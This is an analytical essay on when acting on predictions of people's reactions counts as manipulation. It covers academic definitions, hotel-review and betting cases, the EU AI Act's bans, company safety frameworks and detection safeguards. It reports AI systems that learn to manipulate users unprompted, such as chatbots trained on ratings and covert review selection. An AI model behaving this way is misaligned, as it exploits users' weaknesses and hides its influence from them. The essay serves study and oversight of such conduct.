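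## When using a prediction is manipulation, and which rules apply

A model may predict that a customer will accept an offer at two in the morning. The customer might accept because they work nights or because they are lonely and tired, and the prediction would be the same either way. Whether the company manipulates the customer by acting on the prediction depends on what the company does and how one defines manipulation.

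### Two accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about their own decision. The weakness can be a bias most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or something particular to one person, such as debt. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one, are both open. Deception is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also work on emotions or use only true statements.

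Susser and colleagues think manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, because they act for reasons they can't recognise. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, objects that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If so, researchers have to show a loss of autonomy by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the definition of manipulation. The hotel game recorded only choices and points, so it could not show such a loss.

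Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are more interested in systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. They describe four features that a definition could use:

- **Incentive:** the system gets a higher reward if it changes the person. In a diagram of causes and effects, a path leads from the system's action through the person's beliefs or behaviour to the reward.
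- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective. This does not require consciousness.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

All four are hard to measure. Intent is hard to establish without access to the system's internal model of the world. Asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes. Harm is hard to judge because people's opinions and tastes also change without AI, and researchers may disagree about which changes are bad.

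### Three cases

The table applies both accounts to three uses of a prediction.

| Use of the prediction | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Incentive and intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the true review most likely to sell a hotel | Borderline | Both | Partial | Depends on the comparison |
| Remind a patient to take medicine when they are most likely to respond | No, if the patient agreed to the timing | Both | Low | Unlikely |
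| Send a betting offer when a customer is probably in low spirits | Yes | Both | High | Likely |

Customers can read the selected review but not the six the sender left out. How covert this is depends on what they know, and receivers in the original hotel experiment did not know that the sender had picked the review from seven. If the sender exploits a weakness, it is that people make too little allowance for selection, as Farina and colleagues found. The sender could not exploit a customer who allowed for it fully. Sending a true review can still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes that really happened.

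The medicine reminder shows that incentive and intent aren't enough to make a practice manipulative. An app that earns its reward when patients take their pills has both, and so does a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn. The reminder differs from manipulation because the patient asked for the help and because it corrects a weakness instead of exploiting it. If the app secretly timed its reminders for moments when the patient felt guilty, it would be closer to a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, which Susser and colleagues consider plausibly manipulative. They add that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, so showing that a practice is manipulative doesn't establish that it should be banned.

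The betting offer exposes a problem with both accounts. Suppose the company adds the line "We sent this because you seem to be having a bad night." The influence is now disclosed, so Susser and colleagues' account would not count it as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion if the customer knowingly agrees to the influence, and coercion if the customer is aware of it but does not agree. The customer can delete the offer, so coercion is too strong a word, but persuasion is too mild if the offer works only because the customer is miserable. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses the same features to interpret European law, also concludes that covertness is a good but fallible indicator of manipulation. A definition based on whether the influence exploits or bypasses someone's judgement handles the disclosed offer better.

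Requiring intent also causes problems. A company could train a model on sales data, find that offers sent at two in the morning sell well, and never ask why. If the offers worked because customers were lonely at that hour, the company would be exploiting their loneliness without intending to. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to do something similar, even from a harmless detail such as a user's favourite colour. For such systems, incentive and harm are probably more useful tests than intent, because an investigator can examine what the system was rewarded for and what happened to the customers without deciding what anyone intended.

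### The argument from prediction to manipulation

The case for expecting manipulation from accurate models of receivers has four premises:

1. Models predict people's reactions well enough to be useful.
2. Senders can use the predictions to choose messages.
3. Senders gain by doing so.
4. Receivers can't correct for it.

The models may have mostly learned what works on people in general, since the best model of Apel and colleagues did slightly better without the receiver's history. That would narrow premise 1 but not refute it. A sender that can't tell people apart can't exploit their individual weaknesses, but if it has a million customers, it can still profit from a bias that most of them share.

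Premise 2 is less certain. The automated hotel sender had a fairly accurate predictor but still did worse than a simple rule, while a predictor did help chatbots persuade people in political conversations. A sender can't know whether its own predictor will help without testing it on people.

Reputation is the best reason to doubt premise 3, because customers who feel cheated may not come back. But it restrains a sender only if customers can discover that they were misled, and a guest who has a bad stay after reading an honest-looking review may blame bad luck. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a longer horizon gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. A recommender can't get someone addicted with a single video, but it might over months. A long relationship may therefore discourage obvious tricks while encouraging a system to build habits without customers noticing.

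Premise 4 is too strong as stated. Receivers can become more sceptical with experience, and they could also get help from the same kind of model that the sender uses. Suppose a consumer group has a model that predicts how often people accept a hotel after reading the review they were shown and after reading a typical one. The effect of the sender's choice on the average customer is then

change in expected result = (*p*ₛ − *p*ₜ) × *v*

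Here *p*ₛ is the predicted acceptance rate with the review the sender showed, *p*ₜ is the rate with a typical review, and *v* is what a customer gains on average by going. With invented rates of 80% and 45%, the glowing review of Hotel 3, where *v* is −0.56, leaves the average customer about 0.20 points worse off. With the same rates at Hotel 8, where *v* is +1.19, the review leaves the average customer about 0.42 points better off. An auditor could add up these figures for a whole site, and a customer's own software could warn them when the figure is negative.

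This defence needs information that the sender usually controls, such as the reviews it held back and what customers later thought of their stays. The sender also has more records to train its model on. So the objection shows that receivers could correct for the influence if someone gave them the data and tools. Whether they get these depends more on policy than on technology.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that senders will influence people effectively. Concluding that senders will manipulate people also requires assuming that the most effective messages tend to exploit a weakness, which they often don't. Useful information sells good hotels, and when Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their system for equal earnings in the investment game, the same method produced fairer results. The assumption is most plausible when the product is bad for the customer and the sender's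 reward doesn't reflect that harm, as with the worst hotels.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain uses of AI outright. Two of its bans have covered manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to an AI system when all of these are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
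2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A loan offer aimed at people whom a model identifies as desperately poor could fall under it. A betting offer aimed at someone sad after a break-up probably would not, because a passing mood is not on the list, so a regulator would have to use Article 5(1)(a).

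According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies even when no one intends to manipulate, although the Act's word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The Act's text covers a system's effect as well as its objective. This matters for systems that learn from sales or ratings, because their owners may not have known what the systems were learning.

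The harm threshold excludes most everyday cases. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), whether harm is significant depends on the circumstances, including how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, so courts may interpret the threshold differently.

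Suppose a European travel site used the automated hotel sender that Raifer and colleagues built.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | The hotel sender |
|---|---|
| AI system | Yes, because learned predictors choose the review |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, because the reviews are genuine but the selection is hidden |
| Impaired ability to decide | Arguable, because the customer lacks the other six reviews |
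| A different decision | Likely for some customers, but hard to prove for any one of them |
| Significant harm | Unlikely from one disappointing stay |

The site would therefore probably not break the ban, mainly because the harm is too small. That could change if the site used the program to sell expensive, non-refundable holidays to people in debt. Ordinary consumer law fits the basic case better, because the European Union's rules on misleading omissions and misrepresented reviews do not require significant harm.

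The AI Act also applies differently to the two hotel senders, for reasons that have little to do with their effects. Its definition of an AI system excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The sender that always shows the highest-scoring review follows such a rule, so Article 5 would not cover it, even though it was the more successful of the two.

Companies that break any of the AI Act's Article 5 bans, including those on manipulation, risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures for Article 5's newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

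Enforcement has so far focused on matters other than manipulation, and the Article 5 bans on manipulation had apparently produced no prominent case by October 2026, 20 months after they began to apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first real test of the AI rules to that month, and it concerned incidents at AI laboratories. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers in August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. These powers are separate from the Article 5 bans.

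### What the AI companies have committed to

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat manipulation quite differently.

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. The company argued that persuasion needs society-level solutions and does not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

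OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and defines it mainly through influence operations and election interference. It describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, because a company can watch the accounts involved. It is less convincing for a model's general tendency to exploit users, which experiments can measure before release.

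OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the change to the growing ability of OpenAI's models to carry out cyberattacks, not to persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the level. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions, and this could reasonably result in severe additional harm. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It recommends the same security for such a model as for one that helps with cyberattacks, but calls the manipulation level exploratory.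 The framework's April 2026 version also added lower warning levels for other risks but not for manipulation.

Google's framework treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm. A model that learns, without anyone planning it, to exploit users because they reward it does not fit that category well. Google's research is broader. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that randomly assign people to a model explicitly told to manipulate, a model given no such instruction, or no AI, so the researchers can see how often a model attempts manipulation unprompted.

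Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Manipulation does appear in the scaling policy as a sign of misalignment. Under the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, developers may need evidence that their models don't tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its website still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

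All three companies designed these frameworks for catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, for example, includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An AI sales agent that cost ten million customers €20 each would do €200 million of damage, but frameworks like these probably wouldn't stop it. Consumer law and the companies' usage policies would have to cover it instead.

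### What different safeguards would detect

Limiting how much history a company may store would make it harder to time an offer for a particular person's bad night. It would do little against messages that exploit a bias most people share, and a chatbot can still learn a lot within one conversation. Without personal data, the chatbots in the political trials would have been only slightly less persuasive. A storage limit alone also would not help anyone detect manipulation, and if the company deletes its records of which message it sent to whom, and why, it destroys the evidence an auditor would need. A better rule might bar the sales system from using old records but have an independent body keep a sealed copy.

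Disclosure makes influence less covert, but its effect depends on what the company discloses. The "Sponsored" labels in the book-shopping experiment helped people identify promoted books without clearly changing what they chose. A hotel site could instead tell customers that it picked one review out of seven because that review sells best, which would give them a reason to trust it less. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests a more active form of disclosure, an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. It measures whether the interface reduces the shift in users' beliefs, which is a better test than whether users say they noticed something. But even a perfect warning wouldn't solve the problem of the disclosed betting offer, where the customer knows about the influence and gives in anyway.

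Measuring receivers' outcomes can reveal harm from any technique, including ones nobody has thought of. A company could show randomly chosen reviews to a small share of its customers and compare their satisfaction, refunds and spending with everyone else's. But the average can hide harm to a minority. If 2% of customers each lose 4 points and 98% each gain 0.1, the average customer gains about 0.02 points and the system looks harmless. An auditor should therefore report results separately for the customers whom the company's own model rates as easiest to influence.

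Outcomes other than money matter too. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers would reveal habits that cost no money but that people regret. Companies have little reason to publish these results, since a clear finding of manipulation would damage their business, so a regulator would probably have to require publication.

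Developers can test a system on simulated receivers before release, without harming anyone. They can include rare kinds of people, such as gamblers trying to stop, whom an ordinary trial would rarely recruit. A system that exploits such a simulated person has revealed a tactic worth investigating, but developers learn much less when it doesn't, because simulations have ranked persuaders in the wrong order before, including in the hotel game. The test also covers only the weaknesses that developers list, and a system that learns from millions of real customers may find others.
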